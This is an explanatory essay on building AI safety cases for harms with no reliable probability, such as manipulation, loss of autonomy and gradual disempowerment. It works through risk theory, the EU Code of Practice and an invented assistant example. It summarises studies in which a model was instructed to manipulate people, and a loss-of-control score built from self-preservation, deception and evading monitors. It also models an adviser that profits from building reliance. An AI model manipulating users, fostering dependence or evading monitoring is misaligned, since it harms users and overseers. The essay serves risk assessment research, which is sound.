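# How AI Safety Cases Assess Harms That Have No Reliable Probability

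## What a safety case must say about risk, and why some harms have no probability to report

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Nuclear operators and aircraft engineers have written them for decades. Since 2024, researchers, governments and some AI companies have taken up the idea for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems). Most of that work deals with catastrophes that anyone would recognise on the day they happened, such as a biological attack or the failure of a power grid.

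Other harms fit the format less well. An AI system may manipulate people, which here means influencing their beliefs or actions by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement, and leaving them or others worse off. It may cause a loss of autonomy, a lasting decline in a person's ability to form their own beliefs and values and to act on them. As AI takes over roles that people used to fill, human influence over the economy, culture and the state may also slowly shrink, which is known as gradual disempowerment. A developer who must show that the risk is acceptable has to do so even though nobody has measured how often these harms occur and, in some cases, nobody has defined what to measure.

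### Where safety cases come from and how they are built

Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance had traditionally meant obeying design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. The safety case requires the operator to do that work, explain why the plant is safe and defend the explanation to a reviewer. British nuclear regulation still works this way. In June 2026 the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) replaced two older guides for inspectors with one shorter guide, and its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity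 and duplication* (2026) repeats the principle that the "dutyholder", the company responsible for the site, writes and owns the case.

The best-known failure comes from aviation. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing everyone on board. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who had led the official inquiry, later described the background in a speech to the nuclear industry. Pipes at 400 degrees ran through the bottom of the fuselage, where leaking fuel could reach them. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not caused alarm. The Ministry of Defence outsourced the aircraft's safety case in 2004–5, and the contractors produced a large amount of paper. The hazard was physical and decades old, and an engineer could have pointed to it. Feakins and colleagues use the industry term "paper safety" for a case that only rubber-stamps a decision, and that danger is surely greater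 when the hazard has no location.

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The argument is structured as a tree, starting with a top-level claim, for example that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable risk. The writer splits this claim into sub-claims that together imply it, and keeps splitting until each one is narrow enough to rest on evidence such as a test result or an expert report. Reviewers start by presuming that the system is unsafe, and the writer must persuade them otherwise.

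In an illustrative sketch for a present-day AI system, Buhl and colleagues call a risk unacceptable if the system has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. They then argue that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. They support this with sub-claims that name the dangerous capabilities it lacks, and use evaluation reports and outside testers' findings as evidence.

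A safety case depends heavily on the arguments that connect its evidence to its claims. An older ONR text, quoted in the slides *Introduction to Safety Case Presentation*, calls for a "trail from safety claims through arguments to evidence". Feakins and colleagues find that AI safety cases sometimes leave out the arguments. One case supports its claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyber-attack with test evidence alone, without explaining why a poor score on those tests means little danger outside them. It is also unclear whether safety cases make systems safer. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly think they do, that some critics blame the method for false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence either way.

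### Risk, chance and ignorance

ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for writers of safety standards, defines risk by the probability and the severity of harm, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) adopt that definition in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. A simple model from insurance makes the combination exact. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use it in *Dark Speculation*, a paper on estimating AI catastrophes. The total loss up to time *t* is

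*X(t)* = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ

where *n* is the number of harmful events up to that time and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. If events arrive at an average rate of λ per year, and the average loss per event is *m*, the expected loss over *t* years is λ × *t* × *m*. The rate carries the likelihood and the average loss carries the severity.

An analyst can estimate λ in two ways, which correspond to two meanings of probability. The first is an observed frequency, such as the number of past meltdowns divided by the total years that reactors have run. The second is a degree of belief, or how strongly a person expects an event given what they know. Bayesian methods start with a prior degree of belief and revise it as evidence comes in.

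The two meanings matter because uncertainty also comes in two kinds. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation, such as the number of heads in the next ten tosses of a fair coin. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the coin is fair. A thousand practice tosses would mostly settle whether the coin is fair, but the next toss would still be unpredictable. Frequencies describe chance well but cannot express lack of knowledge, so risk scientists often recommend subjective probabilities for epistemic uncertainty, as *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) explains.

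Readers usually can't tell from a published probability whether it is a frequency or a degree of belief. Stirling's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* gives the example of nuclear power. Models that regulators used for years put the chance of a large radioactive release from a given reactor at less than once in a million years. After Chernobyl in 1986 and the three meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011, the observed average was worse than once in 4,000 reactor-years. A single tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, so they could arguably be counted as one accident, but that halves the observed rate and still leaves it more than a hundred times the modelled one. The modelled figure was a degree of belief that depended on the model being complete, but people read it as a frequency.

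A distribution can show uncertainty better than a single figure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) sets out nine models of AI-assisted cyber-attack and gives a distribution of yearly risk for each, instead of just the average. The distributions flatten almost everywhere as the assumed AI capability rises, which shows that the experts are less certain about the effects of more capable AI. The method works only when there is a quantity to draw the distribution over, as there was for cyber-attacks.

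People have long disagreed about whether a degree of belief is always available. The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that some uncertainty cannot be measured. Under what people now call Knightian uncertainty, one can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. The paper *Cynefin* (2017) describes the opposing camps. Bayesians hold that one should either model an uncertainty with probabilities or resolve it through discussion that clarifies meaning. Knight's followers use probability only for the cases they call risk. The gap is narrower than it sounds for the writer of a safety case, because neither camp would use a probability for an event whose meaning is unclear.

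### Four obstacles to an estimate

Andy Stirling, who studies science advice to governments, argued in *Nature* in 2010 that experts wrongly treat several kinds of incomplete knowledge as risk. Besides risk, he distinguishes uncertainty in Knight's sense, ambiguity (experts disagree over how to frame the outcomes) and ignorance ("we don't know what we don't know"). Slow harms add a difficulty that his scheme does not single out, because they involve no distinct event to count. There are therefore four obstacles: no adequate record, no agreed definition, no countable event and an incomplete list of outcomes. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is a good contrast because all four obstacles are mild in its case.

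Ransomware attacks leave a record of the victim, the date and usually a sum of money, so an analyst can start from the past rate of attacks and estimate how much AI raises it. Ziosi and colleagues describe a possible scenario in which a moderately resourced group uses AI to collect email addresses at small firms, write the malware and compose convincing phishing messages, increasing both the number of attacks and their success rate.

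The baseline still has faults. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found that damage figures vary widely between sources and that the portals tracking software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI was involved. They also expect attacks made without AI to become harder to find, which would leave nothing to compare AI-assisted attacks with. A footnote in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes the same gap. Even so, an analyst whose estimate is off by some factor because of a poor baseline can later discover the error.

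Manipulation has a partial record. Fraud and propaganda are old, but people who have been skilfully manipulated don't know it and don't complain, so the known cases overrepresent clumsy attempts. No register exists for loss of autonomy through AI advice, and chatbots have been in mass use for only a few years, while the harm is by definition lasting. Gradual disempowerment concerns whole societies, and none has already handed its institutions to AI, so there are no cases from which to calculate a rate. Without a record, a safety case has no frequency to report. It can still give a probability as a degree of belief, but Jackson and colleagues observe that experts struggle to give informed judgements when they have no earlier data to calibrate on.

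A missing definition is a more serious problem, because it leaves nothing definite to hold a belief about. In drug safety, a doctor can identify liver injury from a medicine by laboratory test or scan, and a statistician can add that case to thousands of others. Carpenter and colleagues point out that medicine needed more than a century to build the shared vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that make this possible.

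Nothing comparable exists for autonomy. A woman might ask a chatbot for advice before every job application, large purchase and quarrel with her sister, and say she is happier for it. One assessor might see sensible delegation, much like hiring an accountant, while another sees a decline in her autonomy. Definitions of manipulation also differ. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers refers to strategic distortion aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The definition at the start of this section requires neither scale nor strategy, but it does require that somebody ends up worse off. A chatbot that flatters one man into abandoning his medical treatment therefore meets this section's definition but not the European one.

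Disagreements about ransomware are mostly about how much it costs. For gradual disempowerment, assessors would have to agree on whose influence counts, over what, and compared with which year. Harms like this can be measured, at least by proxy, but each measure depends on how the harm is defined.

The insurance formula also counts events, but a harm that accumulates gradually has no distinct events to count. Someone may lose the habit of deciding for herself over many conversations, each harmless on its own, so an assessor who checks conversations one at a time could pass them all and miss the harm. Incident reporting has the same problem. Under the European code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, counted from when the developer learns of its model's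 involvement. These deadlines suit an event such as a ransomware attack, but the slow erosion of a skill has no obvious day from which to count. Manipulation can be a single event, such as a scam, or a gradual change, such as a drift in public opinion.

Harms that build up gradually can sometimes be estimated. Climate scientists estimate how far temperature, sea level and extinction rates will change, rather than whether a particular event will happen. Carpenter and colleagues note that physical or ecological models yield statistical predictions for most of these quantities. Climate science has an agreed quantity to estimate and a tested account of what changes it, but the study of autonomy has neither. Estimating gradual disempowerment would require several such quantities at once, for the economy, culture and the state.

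The last obstacle to estimating probabilities is that nobody has listed every possible outcome. In nuclear power and aerospace, engineers can specify and bound the ways a system fails. The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a catastrophic accident down into component failures, gave each a probability and combined them. Jackson and colleagues argue that the failures of frontier AI cannot be specified and bounded in this way, because the systems have general-purpose abilities and work in open-ended surroundings. Carpenter and colleagues therefore distinguish the problem from Knightian uncertainty, in which a decision-maker knows what might happen but not the odds. With frontier AI, some of the possible outcomes are themselves unknown. They sort possible events into those already observed, those imagined and those not yet imagined, and propose writing scenarios systematically to move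 events out of the last group.

If the probabilities of the listed outcomes add up to one, no probability is left for unlisted outcomes. An analyst can add a line for "something else" and give it 10 per cent, but there is no severity to multiply that by. Stirling recalls that the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer had seemed inert and benign. A risk assessment at the time could have covered every listed outcome carefully and still omitted damage to the ozone layer.

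Unimagined outcomes are the smallest problem for ransomware, because lost money, leaked data and halted services cover most of what victims report, although even nine attack models include only what their makers thought of. Manipulation has a long catalogue of known tricks, but it was compiled before any single system could hold personal conversations with millions of people. Loss of autonomy can have side effects that depend on scale. For example, if many people take advice from one source, they may begin to make the same mistakes at the same time. Even after that outcome is listed, there may still be others that nobody has thought of. The problem is greatest for gradual disempowerment, because its outcomes are ways in which whole societies might develop.

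### What the European Code requires

Developers cannot wait for these difficulties to clear. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, sets out how companies with the most advanced models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its chairs call it a voluntary tool in a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Companies that sign must assess four specified systemic risks for every model the chapter covers:

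- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale and sophisticated attacks;
- harmful manipulation.

Loss of autonomy and gradual disempowerment are not on this list. Loss of control concerns a model that escapes direction, so it does not cover the disempowerment that could come from systems that obey every instruction. Both harms could still be covered, because signatories must also search for further systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The European Commission's examples include public mental health, democratic processes and concentration of power. A risk found this way counts only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market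 and can spread at scale. A developer could argue in good faith that dependence on a chatbot fails the first test, since a weaker model may cause it just as easily.

Signatories to the Code must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk they identify. Estimates may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, and the Code accepts scores, matrices and probability distributions. Its examples include a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", a pairing such as "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. Signatories also build scenarios of how the harm might happen and apply acceptance criteria set beforehand. They then give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for calling the risk acceptable, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Together, the justification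 and these conditions come close to a safety case in substance.

When there is no record from which to calculate a harm's probability, a developer can write "unlikely" instead of giving a percentage that would imply more knowledge than the developer has. But neither "unlikely" nor "5 per cent" means anything until someone has defined the harm. Ziosi and colleagues note that the Code's examples stay at a high level, and that developers lack specific guidance on how to present an estimate that is useful for a decision and still reflects the uncertainty and the many ways harm could occur.

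### The running example

The following case and all its numbers are invented, and later sections return to it. A company runs a general-purpose AI assistant. Each week 20 million people consult it about personal decisions, such as whether to leave a job, how to answer a difficult parent, or where to put their savings. They have 200 million conversations, or ten per person. The company's top-level claim must be that the current version of the assistant, in ordinary consumer use, does not cause large-scale loss of autonomy. A first draft might split this into two sub-claims: that single conversations do not deceive users or bypass their judgement, and that repeated use does not wear down their ability to decide for themselves.

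Suppose that nobody reported a loss of autonomy last week. The company's analysts could take a shortcut and treat the absence of reports as an absence of cases. If each conversation independently had a probability *p* of causing a loss of autonomy, the chance of seeing none in *n* conversations would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, a standard upper limit at 95 per cent confidence when the count is zero. With *n* at 200 million, the limit is 1.5 in 100 million, or about three harmful conversations a week among 20 million users.

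Few safety cases could report a better number, but this one is worthless because the calculation assumes that a harmful conversation looks harmful and that someone reports it. It also assumes that the harm occurs within one conversation, while the second sub-claim is about how five hundred conversations affect a person over a year. Assessing that effect would require studying users rather than individual conversations, and the company has not yet examined any users for it. If one user in a hundred were losing the ability to make decisions alone, 200,000 people would be affected, and last week's count of reports could still be zero.

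## Defining the harm and finding something to measure

The company's count of zero reports was worthless partly because nobody had decided what counts as lost autonomy. An assessor has to settle whom the harm affects, what changes in those people, by how much, for how long, and compared with what. Each choice can change the conclusion. For example, the woman who asks a chatbot about every large purchase may have less autonomy than she had three years ago but more than a neighbour who asks an overbearing brother.

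### From a vague harm to an outcome

Definitions of related harms differ on whether the harm lies in what people do or in what they are still able to do. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, call someone "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. All of this can happen to someone who has lost no ability. For example, a man might send a chatbot's draft of his comment on a plan to clear a forest, even though it misstates his view and he could easily have written a better one himself. Loss of autonomy is a lasting decline in ability, so disempowering conversations are at most a proxy indicator for it, a measurable stand-in for a harm nobody can measure directly. Sharma and colleagues also exclude lost skills that don't affect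 whether people see the world accurately and act on their values, such as steering by the stars once one has satellite navigation. An assessor of autonomy needs the same exclusion to avoid counting every convenience that replaces a skill as a harm.

A developer assessing manipulation can measure the attempt or its effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Influence that bypasses a person's reasoning wrongs them even if it fails, and this is the process harm. Outcome harm occurs only if the person changes a belief or an action and is worse off as a result. A developer can check for process harm before release by reading what the model writes. To check for outcome harm, the developer has to let the model influence people, and no ethics board would approve an experiment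 that left them seriously worse off. Experiments on manipulation therefore measure something milder than the harm in the safety case.

In the running example, the company might settle the five points as follows. The people are adults who ask the assistant about personal decisions at least once a week. The change is in their ability to make such a decision and carry it out alone. Each participant works through a realistic dilemma on paper, such as whether to take a job in another city. Raters who do not know which group she is in judge whether she identified her options, said what mattered to her and chose accordingly. She counts as a case if she passes this test at the start, fails it later, and still fails after four weeks without the assistant. The company compares users with similar people who were randomly assigned not to receive the assistant. It calls the harm large-scale if, after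 a year, the share of cases among users is more than one percentage point higher than in the comparison group, which would mean more than 200,000 extra cases among its 20 million users.

Critics can now dispute the pass mark or the four weeks, which they could not do when the claim was only about "loss of autonomy". They could also point out that the test omits part of the definition, since a person might pass it even if the assistant had gradually supplied their values.

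The one-point threshold partly reflects what a trial can detect. Suppose 2 per cent of people would fail the test after a year anyway. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial with about 3,800 people in each group has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 3 per cent. To have the same chance of detecting a rise to 2.1 per cent, it would need about 315,000 in each group. The smaller rise would still mean 20,000 more people failing the test, so the company should admit that cost helped to set its threshold.

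### Candidate measures

Few developers will start with a year-long trial. They can choose among several cheaper measures, most of which sit further from the harm.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative tactics in the model's replies | The model's conduct, before release | Whether anyone falls for them |
| Ratings of real conversations | Signs of deference in ordinary use | What users do after they close the chat |
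| Change in a stated belief | Influence on one topic, on one day | Whether the influence was manipulative, and whether it lasts |
| Choices that cost money or effort | Influence strong enough to act on | Decisions with serious stakes |
| Self-reported reliance and attachment | Dependence that users notice | Dependence that they do not notice |
| Willingness to ask other people | Whether the assistant displaces human advice | How well users decide |
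| Decisions made after a spell without the assistant | The ability itself | Changes in what users value |

A newer candidate measure is people's willingness to ask other people for advice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a daily survey of personalised AI users, reports that seeking advice from AI can affect people's stated willingness to seek it from humans. A drop would be ambiguous, because people also stop asking their friends once they have a good answer. The last measure in the table is the closest to the company's outcome, but none of the studies below used it.

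### Ratings of real conversations

Sharma and colleagues carried out the largest study of ordinary use. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team drew a random sample of 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as routine technical help, and kept about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each as none, mild, moderate or severe.

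The ratings covered three kinds of potential for disempowerment: distorted beliefs about reality, value judgements handed to the AI, and actions handed to the AI. For actions, a "mild" rating describes a user who asks whether to send a message now but still makes the decision. A "moderate" user regularly delegates some significant decisions, and a "severe" one delegates many, across several areas of life. For beliefs, the scale runs from the AI letting a wrong statistic pass to the AI confirming a delusion. The team rated potential rather than actual disempowerment because they could rarely tell from a transcript what a user values or does next.

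Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two kinds of distortion was rarer, though each exceeded one in 10,000. Signs that a distortion had taken hold appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations for beliefs and 0.018 per cent for actions. The action cases included users who sent a message the AI had drafted and immediately regretted it. Sharma and colleagues think these two figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

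The rate varies greatly by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, against less than 1 per cent in software development. The invented company's assistant deals only with personal decisions, so the higher figure is more relevant. Of 200 million conversations a week, 8 per cent is 16 million, while the headline rate of 0.076 per cent is 152,000. A safety case could include either number, so a reviewer should ask which severity level and topics it covers.

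Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so the team looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift in topics cannot fully explain the increase. A change in who leaves ratings might explain it. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people complain about them, and personal conversations then make up a larger share of the rated conversations. The trend is a reason to investigate, but a safety case could not present it as growth in the harm.

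Approval ratings have a worse defect as a proxy. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, and to those where they had apparently adopted a false belief. Their approval was below average only where the transcript contained signs of inauthentic judgements or actions. A developer who treated satisfaction as evidence of autonomy would therefore count some of the harm as success.

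The study also has no comparison group. Someone who asks Claude to script a break-up message might otherwise have asked a friend or an internet forum, with better or worse results. Because the team analysed each conversation separately, they could not track a user who returned for instructions every day.

### How many flagged cases are real

When a harm is rare, small errors in the classifier can swamp the real cases. Suppose the invented company runs a classifier over its 200 million weekly conversations, of which 0.05 per cent, or 100,000, really do undermine a user's autonomy. The classifier's sensitivity is 90 per cent, which means that it flags 90 per cent of the real cases. Its false-positive rate is 0.5 per cent, the share of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake. It therefore flags 90,000 real cases and 999,500 harmless conversations. If *p* is the true prevalence, *s* the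 sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are real is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)) = 0.00045 / 0.0054475 ≈ 8 per cent

The classifier flags 0.545 per cent of all conversations, eleven times the true rate. An analyst who knows the error rates can correct for this. If *r* is the share flagged, the true prevalence is (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*), which here gives 0.05 per cent. But a small error in the false-positive rate can change the result substantially. If that rate were 0.4 per cent, the same number of flags would imply a prevalence of 0.16 per cent, three times as high. To estimate the false-positive rate to within 0.02 percentage points, people would have to check about half a million harmless conversations.

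Reading a random sample of the flagged conversations takes less work. In a sample of 1,000, about 83 should be real cases, which would suggest that the classifier caught between roughly 72,000 and 109,000 in total. The sample won't include any of the 10,000 cases the classifier missed, because those are scattered among almost 199 million unflagged conversations.

Sharma and colleagues tested their classifier on 50 conversations, in which severe cases were over-represented, and obtained 350 ratings. The classifier matched the human rating exactly in 74 per cent of them and came within one step in 96 per cent. They give no false-positive rate for severe cases. Because the classifier flagged only 0.076 per cent of all conversations, it cannot have wrongly flagged more than that share, but most of its flags could still be mistaken. If the true rate were 0.01 per cent and the sensitivity 90 per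 cent, only about 12 per cent of the flags would be correct. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

Checking by hand also assumes that the checkers agree on what a real case is. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to detect manipulative tactics, and it was right 95 per cent of the time on clear examples but only 57 per cent on difficult ones. When experts labelled a few of the difficult cases, their agreement with the model was 0.15 and their agreement with lay raters was slightly below 0, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Better classifiers will not settle this disagreement, because it comes from how manipulation is defined.

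### Experiments with a comparison group

Experimenters can randomly assign people to talk to an AI or not, then compare the groups. The UK government's AI Security Institute has done this for political persuasion in three experiments with 19 models and more than 700 issues. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) gives totals of nearly 77,000 British participants and 91,000 dialogues. Gausen's talk on the institute's work, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), puts the persuasive effect of frontier models at 12 to 16 percentage points.

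Effects of that size show that conversation with an AI can change people's minds, but not that the AI manipulated them. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the persuasion research found that the number of facts the model supplied mattered most, more than its size or any tailoring to the individual. A voter who changes her mind after reading relevant facts may have exercised her own judgement.

Akbulut and colleagues tried to separate the two. They recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India for nine studies on public policy, finance and health. Participants rated their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and rated it again. A third read one-sided information cards. Another third talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal but was told not to deceive. The rest talked to the same model, but it was told to use manipulative tactics.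 Based on the published counts and odds ratios, these shares of the participants who began on the opposite side switched sides.

| Topic | Information cards | AI with a covert goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Compared with the cards, the AI told to manipulate had an odds ratio of 3.44 in finance, 2.10 in public policy and 1.42 in health. Participants could also back their view with a small bonus. In finance, 62 per cent of those who had talked to the AI told to manipulate invested the bonus, compared with 52 per cent of those who had read the cards. In the other two fields, the differences in spending were too small to distinguish from chance.

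The model used manipulative tactics in 30 per cent of its replies about policy when told to, and in 9 per cent when given only the covert goal, yet it changed people's minds about policy about equally often in both cases. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of belief, while disparaging an outside group was associated with more. A developer could therefore train a model to stop appealing to fear and report fewer manipulative tactics, even though the model influenced people as strongly as before. The number of tactics would then no longer be a good proxy for the harm.

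Nobody in these experiments talked to an assistant that simply tried to help, so the experiments also cannot show how much an ordinary assistant influences its users. Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company with users in all three countries could not rely on a trial in only one.

These were single sessions. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for a month. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, altered the internal activations of an open model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version and a topic,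 either personal matters or politics. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned a month later.

The researchers measured reliance by asking whether people wanted to talk their problems over with the AI before the next session, and whether they had followed its advice or used what it told them. Reliance was 2.7 points higher on a 100-point scale with the warm versions than with the cold ones, and 8.6 points higher for personal conversations than for political ones. The gap between personal and political conversations grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. After a month, people who had used the warm versions were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no detectable effect of this kind, so a one-session experiment would have missed it.

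Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who grew more distressed at parting from the AI while liking it less, a pattern they regard as a sign of dependency. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. Because that figure compares two kinds of AI rather than users with non-users, the invented company would be wrong to divide its 20 million users by 23 and report 870,000 dependent people. The pattern is also not the same as being unable to decide alone.

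Another trial, by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), is closer to the running example. It studied personal advice from AI and is cited by Sharma and colleagues. People readily followed the advice, and their wellbeing did not improve in the long run. But advice can fail to make people happier without weakening their judgement, so this trial does not answer the company's question either.

### Reliance that grows with use

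A month may still be too short, and Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives a mathematical reason. The paper models an AI that can do nothing except advise a person who is free to ignore it. Let ε be the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round the person does what the advice directs with probability ε, and what they would have done anyway with probability 1 − ε. Reliance then changes according to

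ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how strongly a message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. To see the effect, take invented values of 0.02 for η and 0.01 for δ, and a user who starts at zero and has ten conversations a week. After one conversation ε is 0.02. After a week it is about 0.18, and after ten weeks about 0.63, close to its ceiling of two thirds. A tester who examined only the first conversation would find almost nothing.

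Oberman defines a person's power as the value they can guarantee themselves whatever the adviser says. It is the best result that the person's own strategy can secure if the adviser chooses the worst possible messages. As ε rises, this guarantee can fall or stay level but never rise, provided that the advice can recommend anything the person could have done unaided. A separate disempowerment index measures how far the person has fallen short by time *t*, judged by their original goals:

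Dis(*t*) = *V*(alone) − E[*V*(actual, *t*)]

*V*(alone) is what the person could have attained without the adviser. The other term is the expected value of their current course.

This helps explain why the assessors disagreed about the woman's chatbot use. If the chatbot's advice is good, she does better than she would alone, and the index may be zero or negative. Her guarantee may still have shrunk, because a worse version of the chatbot could exploit her habit of following it. The assessor who compared the chatbot to an accountant was judging her results, while the other was judging how vulnerable she had become to a worse version. A safety case for autonomy should report both users' results and their vulnerability.

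The model also shows how a short test can mislead. In Oberman's worked example, an adviser rewarded for approval in each round never builds reliance in fifteen-round sessions, but at sixteen rounds building reliance becomes its best policy. A developer who tested fifteen-round sessions and then released a product with a long memory would have tested the adviser under a different incentive from the one it has after release. By the same reasoning, certifying a limit on influence once, at release, does not bound the later loss, but an outside cap that holds ε down throughout does bound the loss of the guarantee.

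The model is deliberately crude. It assumes that what the person wants is fixed, and it leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans, which is arguably the purpose of good advice. It also always uses the person's original unaided self as the baseline, although unaided skills can fade. Still, a developer could estimate ε by randomly varying the advice on low-stakes questions and recording how often people's choices follow it.

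### Measures for a whole society

Studies of individual users can at best detect an early stage of gradual disempowerment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they need human work and thought to function. If AI supplies the work instead, a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. These pressures also reinforce each other, because companies that gain from AI can spend the proceeds on shaping policy and public opinion.

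Two existing statistics can serve as indicators for the economy. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60 per cent of American GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and that consumer spending is around 70 per cent of GDP, to show that people drive most of both supply and demand. Statistical offices could also begin to track other quantities suggested by their account, such as the share of state revenue that comes from AI profits and the share of hiring and investment decisions that AI systems make.

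None of these measures would be enough alone. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, the economy grows and people may live well on redistributed income, while labour's share of income drifts towards zero and people's wishes have less and less influence on what the economy does. GDP and household income would not show this at all. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford food or energy, and household budgets would show it, though perhaps too late. A low labour share doesn't always indicate disempowerment, either. A country with many pensioners living on investments could have a low labour share and plenty of human influence, since pensioners vote and own assets.

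National statistics are also hard to use in a safety case because no developer can trace a one-point fall in labour's share to its own product. A developer could more usefully report what its systems do, such as how many decisions they make without a person's approval, and treat the national figures as background. Sharma and colleagues suggest one link between what systems do and what happens nationally. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the people in those teams have stopped acting on their own values, more and more important work will fail to reflect what anyone wants. That remains a hypothesis, and their conversation data do not test it.

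### Combining warning signs into one score

Partial indicators can be combined into a single score. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for the risk that an AI system escapes human control. It tests 13 frontier models on 29 tasks covering 13 aspects of behaviour. These aspects fall under three factors: misaligned motive (such as self-preservation), the capability to do harm (such as skill at cyber-attacks) and evasion of monitoring (such as deception). The paper multiplies the three factor scores, on the view that the danger arises only when all three coincide. The idea comes from theories of crime that combine motive, ability and weak control.

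They then checked the score against 400 simulated cases in which a model could pursue a harmful objective. A model failed a case if it achieved the objective and a monitoring model did not catch it. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. For individual model-scenario pairs, it was 0.57.

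Huang and colleagues describe the score as measuring proximity to the conditions under which control could be lost. It is not a probability of loss of control. A model with factor scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 would get 0.12, but that does not mean any event has a 12 per cent chance of happening. For the product to be a probability, each factor would have to be the probability of something happening, given that the others had happened, and scores on test tasks are not probabilities of that kind. The correlation does not show that the score is a probability either, because it would be the same if the team divided every score by ten.

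The failure rates in the simulations are real frequencies, but only for situations that the researchers built to produce failure. Estimating a yearly risk would also require knowing how often deployed systems encounter such situations and how often a failure becomes irreversible, and nobody has measured either. The correlation is also less reliable than it looks. With 13 data points, a standard 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, and five of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so they are not fully independent. The team also built each scenario from the same aspects that make up the score, which should make a correlation easier to find.

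The score is more useful for comparing models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro have similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often, and the factor scores show that the difference came from evasion of monitoring. A developer could cite a comparison like this as evidence that a new version is closer to being dangerous than the last one, and use it to identify what to fix. But the developer could not enter the score in a risk matrix as a likelihood.

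### The company's first trial

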